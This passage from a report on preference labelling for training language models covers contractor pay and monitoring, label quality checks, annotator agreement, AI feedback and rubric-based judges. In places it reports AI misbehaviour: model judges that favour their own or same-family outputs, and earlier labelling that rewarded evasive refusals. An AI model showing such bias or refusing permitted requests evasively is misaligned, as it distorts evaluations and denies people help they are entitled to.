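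According to Fortune (2026), an AI system now interviews applicants to Mercor about their field, and staff then review the interview. One applicant whom Dzieza calls Katya, a content marketer who had lost work to ChatGPT, also had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who want extra income.

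Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports one of the highest advertised rates. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count by the job board AITraining.jobs, compares rates across platforms and finds that, for a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertises over four times as much as the worst-paying. At the low-paid end of the market, the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States that the union conducted with the advocacy group TechEquity. The union campaigns for these workers, and the respondents do many kinds of data work.

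| Work | Dollars per hour | What the figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data work in the United States | 15 | Median that workers reported | Communications Workers of America |
| Bilingual experts at Mercor | 10 | Lowest advertised rate, January 2026 | Fortune |
| Finance experts at Mercor | Up to 150 | Highest advertised rate, January 2026 | Fortune |
| All work at Mercor | 86 | Average according to the company, January 2026 | Fortune |
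| Law, medicine and finance | 24 to 300 | Median advertised rates at the worst- and best-paying platforms, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Lawyers | 400 | Advertised rate, October 2026 | PYMNTS |

A high hourly rate does not guarantee a high income. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report from August, says that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $930 a week each, or roughly 11 hours of work at the company's average rate. The estimate is rough because the figures date from different months and some people work far more than others.

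Unpaid time further reduces the earnings of people on low rates. In the union's survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week. Someone who worked those hours at $15 an hour and waited another eight without pay would earn less than $12 for each hour spent working or waiting. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance.

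### Secrecy, monitoring and cancelled projects

Katya's managers never told her whose model she was training. They referred only to "the client", which Dzieza describes as normal in the industry. If workers find out, their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, including colleagues. One Mercor agreement let workers say only that they were providing expertise in their field to help a leading AI laboratory improve its models. Some workers were so afraid of breaking the rules that they invented code names for projects that already had code names, such as "Poe" for "Raven".

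This secrecy makes it hard to repeat what Stiennon and colleagues did. Their labellers could ask the researchers what a good summary was for, and argue about difficult cases. Workers in 2026 may have a chat channel and supervisors, but these belong to an intermediary company. One of Dzieza's interviewees spent his days marking, to the millisecond, when people in recordings started and stopped speaking. He could only guess that the work would help chatbots hold more natural conversations.

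Projects can also stop without warning. Katya's first paused after two days, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the deposit on a flat. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account by a television worker, describes a project that was meant to provide 20 hours a week for two months. The writer got about 10 hours a week for two weeks before the project ended one morning. After such experiences, people take work whenever it appears. In one exchange that Dzieza quotes, a worker asked how long the evening's tasks would last, and a colleague wanted to know "whether I can sleep or not".

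Mercor responds to this kind of complaint by saying that "Contractors on Mercor's platform choose when and how much to work". They can turn down tasks, but when a few hours of work arrive at short notice and hundreds of people compete for them, contractors who don't start right away may miss the work altogether.

Almost all the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the requirements grew while the time limits and pay shrank. Katya's third project resembled her first, except that she also had to write requests that the model would fail. She had the same time limit and earned $8 an hour less. Managers removed people who could not keep up and brought in new recruits.

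A program called Insightful recorded working time to the second and monitored what people did on their computers. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris saw colleagues disappear from projects after they mentioned running over the time limit. Chris started switching the timer off to read instructions, and kept working without pay when a task took too long. The companies told Dzieza that they need this software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from cheating by using AI. The concern about cheating is legitimate, because clients are paying for human expertise and training a model on AI-written text can make the model worse.

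Some labellers have had good experiences. Katya liked her first project, and contractors told Advisor Perspectives that the pay was excellent. Many still have mixed feelings about the purpose of the work. In the union's survey, 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. Futurism reports that a video editor who rated clips for Mercor told the Wall Street Journal, "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday."

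Some evidence suggests that these conditions damage the data. Over half of the surveyed workers who had a target time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. In addition, 87% said that they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Dzieza gives the more direct example of a retail expert who was writing requests that would defeat a chatbot. The time allowed for each request fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a request that they could not answer. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded as if AI had written it and had it rewrite anything that did, so a client paying for a person's knowledge of retail received text partly written by AI.

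That is one worker's account, and the survey measured workers' beliefs about their accuracy rather than their actual accuracy. Both fit what Ziegler and colleagues suspected in 2019, that people under pressure to work fast find a quicker task than the one the researchers intended. A company could test this directly by giving the same comparisons to two groups with different time limits and checking both groups' answers against those of experts with no time limit.

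## Checking the labels and reading disagreement

Developers have no answer key for comparisons such as a labeller's choice between two lists of career advice. They check these choices indirectly, against the answers of other labellers, the researchers or the same labeller at another time. These checks catch careless work fairly well, but disagreement between two careful people is harder to interpret.

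### Four checks on labels

One check is to mix in questions with known answers, as Scale AI did for Ziegler and colleagues. The company kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, which affected how often that person got a test question. Such questions catch people who click at random. But Scale AI chose questions on which its trusted labellers agreed, and these are probably easier than average. Someone can therefore pass them and still judge close pairs badly. Test questions also add to the cost. In a short training run, they and the discarded work of poor labellers could easily outnumber the labels the researchers used.

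In a shared pool, like the one Stiennon and colleagues used, several people label the same question, and nobody needs to know the correct answer. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five labellers each. Comparing the labels shows who often disagrees with the others, but not whether that person is careless or unusually careful.

In researcher calibration, the researchers answer some of the questions themselves. Stiennon and colleagues used this to interpret each labeller's confidence ratings, since one person's "fairly sure" may be as reliable as another's "certain". For each labeller, they found the confidence level above which they expected the labeller's answers to match the researchers' 80% of the time. They used only answers above that level when choosing between reward models.

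The fourth check is for drift, a gradual change in labellers' standards as they gain experience or new people join. Most of Stiennon's batches included some comparisons between a summary from the supervised model and one written by a person. If labellers' preference between these two unchanged sources shifts, their standards have probably changed. The preference stayed roughly constant throughout the project.

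Researchers still discard a fair amount of data after such checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people judged responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The team dropped 151 of 972 judgements because participants gave incomplete responses, failed attention checks or otherwise behaved abnormally.

### How often people agree

The agreement rate is how often two judges choose the same response. It means little without a baseline, because two people who guess will agree half the time when choosing between two responses and a quarter of the time when choosing between four. The last column of this table adjusts for this by giving the agreement above chance as a percentage of the maximum possible, so guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100.

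| Study and task | Who is compared | Agreement (%) | Chance (%) | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful text | Labellers with each other | 38 | 25 | 17 |
| | Labellers with researchers | 44 | 25 | 25 |
| | Researchers with each other | 62 | 25 | 49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Labellers with each other | 46 | 25 | 28 |
| | Labellers with researchers | 38 | 25 | 17 |
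| | Researchers with each other | 61 | 25 | 48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries from one model | Labellers with researchers | 77 | 50 | 54 |
| | Researchers with each other | 73 | 50 | 46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, all training data | Labellers with researchers | 73 | 50 | 46 |
| | Labellers with each other | 72 | 50 | 44 |
| InstructGPT, mixed requests | Screened labellers with each other | 72.6 | 50 | 45 |
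| | Unscreened labellers with each other | 77.3 | 50 | 55 |
| Anthropic, 2022, dialogue | Labellers with researchers | About 63 | 50 | 26 |

The 50% baseline assumes ties are left out, as in Stiennon and colleagues' paper. The 2019 figures come from the appendix to Ziegler's paper. Its main text gives 38% and 46% as the researchers' agreement with labellers, but the appendix gives them as the labellers' agreement with each other.

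On Reddit summaries, Ziegler's labellers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. One would expect this if many labellers shared a standard that the researchers did not, such as rewarding copied sentences. The gap is only slightly larger than the margins of error, so it is weak evidence on its own.

After adjusting for chance, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about as often in 2020 as in 2019. This suggests that the summaries were about as hard to judge in both studies, and that the improvement in 2020 came from the labellers. The difference between 77% and 73% in Stiennon's study is within the margins of error.

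Agreement also depends heavily on which pairs people judge. In Stiennon's study, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient labellers on the easiest comparisons. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same tuned model. A company could therefore raise its agreement rate by choosing easier pairs, but the reward model would learn less from them.

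This makes it risky to rank labelling teams by their agreement rates. InstructGPT's unscreened labellers agreed more often than the screened ones, but the two groups may have judged different material. Anthropic's 63% comes from about 320 comparisons. The researchers suspected this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

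### Why three votes help less than expected

If single labels are unreliable, an obvious remedy is to collect three and take the majority. Suppose each labeller picks the better summary 72% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.37 + 0.44 = 0.81

Three votes should therefore raise accuracy from 72% to 81%. When Stiennon and colleagues tried this on comparisons with enough shared labels, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to only 77%.

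Part of the gap comes from the researchers' own mistakes, so the labellers may be more accurate than their 72% agreement with a researcher suggests. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, as they would if each were right 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73). A labeller who is right 82% of the time would agree with such a researcher 72% of the time. The majority of three such labellers would be right 91% of the time but would match the researcher only 78% of the time, because even a correct majority would disagree with a researcher who was wrong.

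That is close to the measured 77%, so noise in the researchers' labels could account for most of the gap. The calculation is rough because it assumes every pair is equally hard and takes the researchers' agreement from a different set of comparisons.

Shared mistakes could explain the rest. If a summary reads well but gets a detail wrong, all three labellers may miss the error, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most voters make. More votes also don't help when all the labellers share a standard that the developers don't want, as in the 2019 study.

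Extra votes also use up labels. With three labels, a team can get three votes on one comparison or single votes on three different comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues usually chose single votes.

They also found that labels given with low confidence improved the reward model less than confident ones, but that discarding them generally made it less accurate. Labels that are right 60% of the time still carry some information, and the reward model can average out much of the random error over tens of thousands of comparisons. It can't average out errors that consistently favour the same kind of response, so a labeller with a systematic bias may do more harm than one who makes random mistakes.

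### Disagreement as error or as difference

The calculation above assumes that one response in every pair is better and that anyone who picks the other has made a mistake. Quality control traditionally rests on the same assumption, and some evidence from summarisation supports it. When OpenAI's researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Many of their disagreements may have been oversights that a colleague could point out, although people also give way to each other in discussion.

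Others argue that much disagreement is legitimate. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate annotation errors, such as misreading the instructions, from "human label variation", which comes from ambiguous tasks and differences between people. Better training and clearer instructions can reduce errors, but they argue that developers should preserve the variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They cite Zhang and colleagues, who found disagreement in over 30% of examples across two preference datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

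A majority label hides this variation. Suppose three of five labellers prefer blunt career advice and two prefer gentle advice. The dataset records that the blunt answer is better, just as it would if all five had chosen it. Training then rewards a decisive choice as much on a contested question as on a settled one. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing each labeller's answers, as the HelpSteer2 team did after first releasing only averages. Where a system has to give one answer, they suggest also recording the minority view, as courts do with dissenting opinions.

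To study how judgements vary, researchers need several people to judge the same prompt and each person to make many judgements. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains people's ratings of chatbot responses in conversation, but the median participant completed only six conversations. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a later dataset, Community Alignment, in which the median is 26. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in that dataset, and 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

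The Community Alignment team also changed the responses that people choose between, sampling them so that they would differ from each other. Responses sampled from a model in the usual way tend to be similar, which gives people little chance to show different tastes. If both lists of career advice are gentle, someone who wants blunt advice can't show that preference. High agreement in an ordinary dataset may therefore be partly due to the similarity of the responses.

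*PluriHarms* (2026) gives more direct evidence that some differences are real. Its 100 participants rated how harmful 150 prompts were, including prompts chosen because they were likely to divide people. Education and previous experience of toxic content helped explain who disagreed with whom, and methods predicted ratings better when they took account of who the rater was. If all the disagreement were random error, knowing who gave a rating would not help to predict it. But some of the improvement could come from raters' habits in using the scale.

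### Who the labellers were

If people differ systematically, a model's behaviour depends partly on whom the developers hired. The surveys from three of the early studies were small, and OpenAI's were voluntary.

| Group | People surveyed | Nationality or location | White (%) | Women (%) | Degree or higher (%) | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries, 2020 | 21 | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 43 | 62 | About 85 | Nobody 60 or over |
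| OpenAI, InstructGPT, 2022 | 19 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 32 | 44 | 89 | Nobody 65 or over |
| Anthropic, selected Mechanical Turk workers, 2022 | 28 | All in the United States | 68 | 46 | 71 | Nobody 55 or over |

The groups differ from each other as well as from the public. More than half of the InstructGPT respondents were Southeast Asian, while Anthropic's selected workers were mostly white Americans. All three groups were highly educated and included few or no older people. *PluriHarms* links education, among other traits, to judgements of harm, so the imbalance in education may affect what models learn to refuse.

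Stiennon and colleagues argued that people affected by a model should be among its labellers, especially for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour. But a team of 20 to 40 can't statistically represent the public, since a group with a 5% share of a team of 20 has only one member. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers borrow from opinion surveys by defining the population they want to represent, recruiting to quotas, and giving more weight to groups that are still under-represented.

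Weighting only helps if the labels reflect something members of a group share. It won't improve answers that the same people would change a few days later.

### Answers that may not be preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers have debated how to combine people's preferences without first checking whether people's answers express preferences at all. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other people have relevant views but form a judgement on the spot, so their answer depends on what the question brings to mind.

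Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both patterns in PRISM. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as answers with no preference behind them. For example, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello". They classed another 14 as judgements formed on the spot. In one of these, someone gave 87 and later 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. They attributed four more cases to confusion or inattention, and only one to a real but unsettled view.

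These cases show that unstable answers exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected them for having different scores. In the PluriHarms data, they compared each person's ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One participant rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. This analysis used only three pairs of prompts, which one researcher judged to be equivalent.

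The paper claims that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but the counts in its appendix suggest a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared the majority verdict from all raters with the verdict from each half of the group. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of these two counts, as a share of all prompts.

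"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning in this result. The researchers measured how much each person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separated mild privacy questions from serious ones could therefore count as inconsistent without ever changing their answer to a repeated question. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the others would make the labels stricter. Stricter labels are not necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

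They acknowledge that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their evidence also comes from numerical ratings, which can drift even when someone's choice between two responses would stay the same.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests choices between pairs directly. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had first called that response "much better", but only 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The remaining cases were not necessarily reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". Someone choosing at random among the five options would have favoured the same response 40% of the time. The sample is small, but the participants were judging answers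 to their own questions, about which people probably have relatively firm preferences.

Two people with identical tastes would also agree only about 68% of the time if each changed their answers as often as these participants did. Stiennon's labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but agreement at that level does not show that labellers have different values.

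Developers need to ask the same people again, as well as asking different people, to tell these explanations apart. If someone's answer changes from week to week, the two responses may be hard to choose between, or the person may not care. If two people each repeat their own choice but disagree with each other, the difference is more likely to be real, though they may still have understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, in which case developers should clarify the question before treating the answers as a conflict of values.

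Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's questions, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't answer the repeats from memory. In their example of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a budget of $5,000.

### Labellers who secretly use chatbots

Checks based on consistency could make a dataset look more reliable even as it came to contain less human judgement, because labellers can ask a chatbot for the answer, as the retail expert in Dzieza's reporting did when writing requests. A labeller who pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its verdict would probably do well on easy questions with known answers. Labellers who used the same chatbot would also tend to agree with each other, and their answers might change less from week to week than a person's own.

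The chatbot's verdicts would not closely match the missing judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model asked to predict which response participants preferred was right on 59.6% of pairs where participants had a strong preference. It also chose more of the responses that used personal information about the user than the users did. Copied verdicts could therefore teach a reward model the chatbot's bias while the developers believed they were paying for people's preferences.

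Monitoring software may catch labellers who open a chatbot on their work computer, but not those who use a phone. Developers could also look for labellers whose choices match a popular chatbot's unusually often, particularly on pairs where careful labellers tend to disagree with it. A close match would be a reason to talk to the labeller, but it wouldn't prove cheating, since some people will share the chatbot's taste.

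## Dividing the judging between people and models

Many developers use AI feedback openly, unlike labellers who cheat by secretly copying a chatbot's verdict. For each kind of judgement, a team can use a person, a model, or a model that applies criteria written by a person. Models are far cheaper and faster than people, and in several experiments, policies trained on their labels performed about as well as policies trained on ordinary human labels. People seem to add most when they check the cases that models get wrong and have good tools for doing so.

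### Written principles in place of harm labels

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They trained it in two stages and wrote a separate set of 16 principles for each.

A model tuned only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. It then criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, repeating this four times. Fine-tuning a base model on the rewritten answers produced the starting policy.

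In the reinforcement-learning stage, this policy wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate model was given them with a principle from the second set, such as an instruction to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label was the pair of probabilities this model gave to answers A and B, so a close call might count as 55 to 45 instead of a clear win. This worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. A reward model and then the policy were trained as usual, using 182,831 of these comparisons combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

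People who compared the finished models found this one less harmful than a similarly helpful model tuned on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the comparison was not entirely fair. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier project, where labellers had rewarded evasive refusals. Workers in the new test were told to prefer a response that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasive one, an instruction the original labellers never received.

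Written principles make it easier to change the standard. With too much training, one model became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human labels, they would have had to collect new comparisons.

### Human and AI labels compared

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and model labels more directly. The researchers, at Google, took OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, which people had labeled, and had the language model PaLM 2 label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, tuned a smaller PaLM 2 model against each reward model, and asked people to judge the results.

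Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used the same two sources of data, with GPT-4o as the labeller, and also tested a mixture. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and looked for pairs where the model fitted the label poorly or contradicted it, since those labels were most likely to be wrong. They replaced some of these with human labels, retrained the reward model and repeated the process. The mixture used 6% to 7% of the number of human labels needed for full human labelling.

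| Study and task | Measure (%) | AI labels | Original human labels | Cleaned human labels | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | People preferred it to the supervised model | 71 | 73 | – | – |
| Lee and colleagues, helpful dialogue | People preferred it to the supervised model | 63 | 64 | – | – |
| Lee and colleagues, harmless dialogue | People judged the response harmless | 88 | 76 | – | – |
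| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred it to the supervised model | 49.2 | 51.0 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, summaries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred it to the supervised model | 59.2 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 62.3 |

AI labels came within two points of the original human labels in every row except harmlessness, where they did clearly better. When Google's evaluators compared the two tuned models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue.

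The results for the mixture are less certain. The "human" corrections in that experiment came from the existing datasets rather than new labelling, after the team had reversed the 25% of dialogue labels and 20% of summary labels that a reward model disagreed with. Real labellers would make more mistakes than these cleaned labels contain, and a model judged the final outputs.

The large gain from cleaning suggests that the original labels were noisy. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives similar evidence. It used a model with only 125 million parameters to label Anthropic's dialogues for a model ten times larger. The larger model scored 65.9 on gold reward accuracy when it learned from these labels, compared with 64.4 when it learned from the human labels. Using only the 30% of labels about which the small model was most confident raised the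 score to 67.7. Such a small model is unlikely to understand the conversations better than people do, but its labels may be more consistent. These experiments show that AI labels can match those of ordinary crowdworkers, which is easier than matching those of careful experts.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) question where the gains from AI feedback come from. Developers often had a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 write the examples for supervised fine-tuning, then had a stronger one such as GPT-4 judge responses. The judging may have helped mainly because it gave the model being trained its first chance to learn from the stronger model. When GPT-4 wrote the examples instead, supervised fine-tuning alone beat existing AI-feedback methods.

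That can't explain every gain. In one of Lee's experiments, the judge was the same model as the starting policy, and it scored each response from 1 to 10 with no separate reward model. People preferred the tuned policy's responses 66% of the time.

### Agreement and bias in model judges

In the Google study, PaLM 2 chose the same response as the human labeller on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% favourably with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in OpenAI's project. But they had tested PaLM 2 only on summary pairs where the labeller was highly confident, while the human figures also covered harder pairs. PaLM 2 would probably have matched people less often on the full set. Smaller versions matched the labeller on only 74% and 63% of the easier pairs.

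Agreement between models and people varies with the task. In *TaP* (2025), models matched people's judgments about 80% of the time, and up to 90%, far more often than in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

*TaP* also found that models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people. This could mean that the models judge more reliably, or that they share biases. If they share biases, five model judges provide much less information than five independent judges would.

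In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four models and three non-expert people compared responses from a policy before and after reinforcement learning. The majority of the models preferred the tuned response in 63.3% of pairs, while the majority of the people preferred it in 50.7% and called more pairs ties. The people may have missed real improvements, or the models may have favored changes that people don't care about. Either way, a team that used only model judges would have measured a larger improvement than the human judges saw.

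Many model judges change their choice when the responses appear in a different order, so Lee and colleagues had the model judge every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Length bias is harder to correct. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested recent models that judge text and images, found them even more vulnerable to wordiness than to order. People also often prefer longer answers, so replacing them with a model does not remove this bias.

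Model judges also tend to favour their own writing. This is difficult to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model's own answer may be better. Researchers can separate bias from quality by using tasks with answers they can check. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them, including when they mark against a rubric. A judge from the same family as the policy may therefore reward the policy's existing habits and overlook mistakes that both models make.

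### Skywork's 40 million comparisons

A team with a limited number of human labellers can have them check a small set of comparisons carefully, then use that set to guide models that label the rest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with 40 million response pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained text written by language models.

The first stage of their method covered about a million pairs and ran in eight rounds:

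1. Models described each pair, including the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response should contain.
2. Labellers corrected these descriptions for a small set of pairs and chose the better response, producing "gold" labels.
3. The team trained a reward model on labels made by models, then tested it on the gold labels.
4. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about, a search found up to eight similar pairs that nobody had checked.
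5. Several language models labelled these new pairs after seeing similar gold examples, and the results went into the next round of training.

In the second stage, the team filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without labellers. They used language models, again guided by gold examples, to relabel only the pairs where the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage differed from the existing label. The team also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked data and used it to check the labels.

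This left 26 million pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on them averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set did not improve results.

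The team tested the human contribution in the first round only, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. Filtering the data with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the models similar gold examples added another 0.9.

But these labellers had considerable help from models. In a second experiment, the same people labelled three comparable sets of pairs with different amounts of help:

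| What labellers had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, no new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the models' descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided labellers may be due to chance. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for giving people better tools than for relying on unaided human judgement.

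The results have two other limitations. The team could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models at this scale, and later models might do better without human help. Labellers also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. The method worked well for questions with fairly clear answers, but this is little evidence of how it would perform on matters of taste.

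### Helping people find flaws

The Skywork labellers had to use a search engine to check facts. They had a language model run code and check the result. Models also marked many objective answers as correct or incorrect in advance, which saved time. Labellers were not allowed to rely entirely on a model and were responsible for the final choice.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) had tried a simpler kind of help, giving people criticisms of summaries written by a model. It found significant gains, even though the task was not especially hard for them. Checking a possible error that has been pointed out is easier for a labeller than searching the whole response.

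But a model's criticisms can also mislead labellers. In the Constitutional AI project, the criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, even when the revised answers were less harmful. Labellers therefore need enough time to check them. With a tight time limit, labellers may accept the criticisms unchecked, and the developers will be paying for AI feedback that takes longer to collect.

People can also help a model judge. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected people's judgements about how an AI agent should handle private information. For each prompt, people (usually two) judged two responses. When the policy wrote new responses to the same prompt, the model judge received those judgements as guidance. This helps with prompts that people have already considered, but new prompts required a reward model trained on all the judgements.

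### Rubrics written by experts and applied by models

A model can also grade responses against rubrics that experts have written. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks where a program cannot check the answer.

*EvoRubrics* (2026) describes the usual way to calculate a score from a rubric. Each criterion has a positive weight if it is desirable and a negative weight if it is not. The judge decides which criteria the response meets, and a program adds up their weights and divides the sum by the total positive weight. For the request for five career ideas, a rubric might give 2 points for listing exactly five and 3 for including something the person could do this week, and take away 2 for advising them to resign immediately. A response that did all three would score (2 + 3 − 2) / 5 = 0.6.

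When experts prepare the criteria and a model applies them, one expert's work can guide the scoring of thousands of responses. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a small model on about 320 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria prepared by experts. Gemini 3 Flash judged the responses, at a cost of about $12 for the whole run. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. A check with a different judge also showed a gain but was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on how Gemini scores responses.

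The choice of judge matters even when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five judges on medical and scientific questions and got substantially different scores. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed worked better than simply averaging the judges, which did not beat the best one.

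Rubrics also bring back the problem that preference tuning was meant to solve, because experts may recognise a good answer without being able to list everything that makes it good. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) combines rubrics with preference comparisons. Sixteen people compared pairs of research reports, and their choices helped train a model to write a rubric for each question. The instructions listed four qualities to consider but gave no weights, so that the choices would show how people balanced them.

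### When to use people

The case for models is strongest when a task has a clear standard and needs many labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared the two on detecting hate speech on TikTok, a classification task rather than a preference task. Classifiers trained on 3,800 GPT labels did as well as those trained on 3,800 human labels, or slightly better. Three of the four classifiers did better with 24,774 GPT labels than with the human labels, and the larger GPT set still cost only a tenth as much as the human set.

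People also make mistakes on material they don't understand. The Skywork team found that models with tools judged mathematics and programming more reliably than its labellers did, and some other pairs were too specialised for anyone but an expert to judge. Paying a non-expert to judge such questions doesn't add much information. But Lee and colleagues argue that trained human experts should remain the standard where a wrong answer could do serious harm, as in medicine or law.

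Human labels are more useful for new tasks, because developers may not yet know what people want. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used them to find out when a chatbot should use what it remembers about someone. It asked participants to choose the answer they would rather receive, without suggesting that a more personal answer was better. A model could have applied a rule instead, but the researchers would first have had to guess the rule.

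Another reason to keep human judges is that people may have a right to a say in how a model behaves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between labellers who extend the designers' judgement, labellers who provide evidence about some question, and labellers who have authority to decide how a model should behave. It places OpenAI's early studies mainly in the first group, since the company selected labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers. A model could fill the first role if it applied the researchers' standard accurately, and the second if its judgements were reliable. But if the public should have a say in how a widely used system handles politics or morals, using a model to predict people's votes can't replace letting them vote.

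Written principles do not settle this either, because someone has to choose them. The Constitutional AI researchers chose theirs in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way and said a wider group should rewrite them.

### What developers disclose

Developers reveal little about how they divide this work. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still depend on human comparisons.

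NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections and the RLHF stage of its Nemotron-Cascade 2 are some of the clearest evidence that developers still use human labels. Smaller open projects often use AI feedback or an existing reward model because they can't pay for new human labels.

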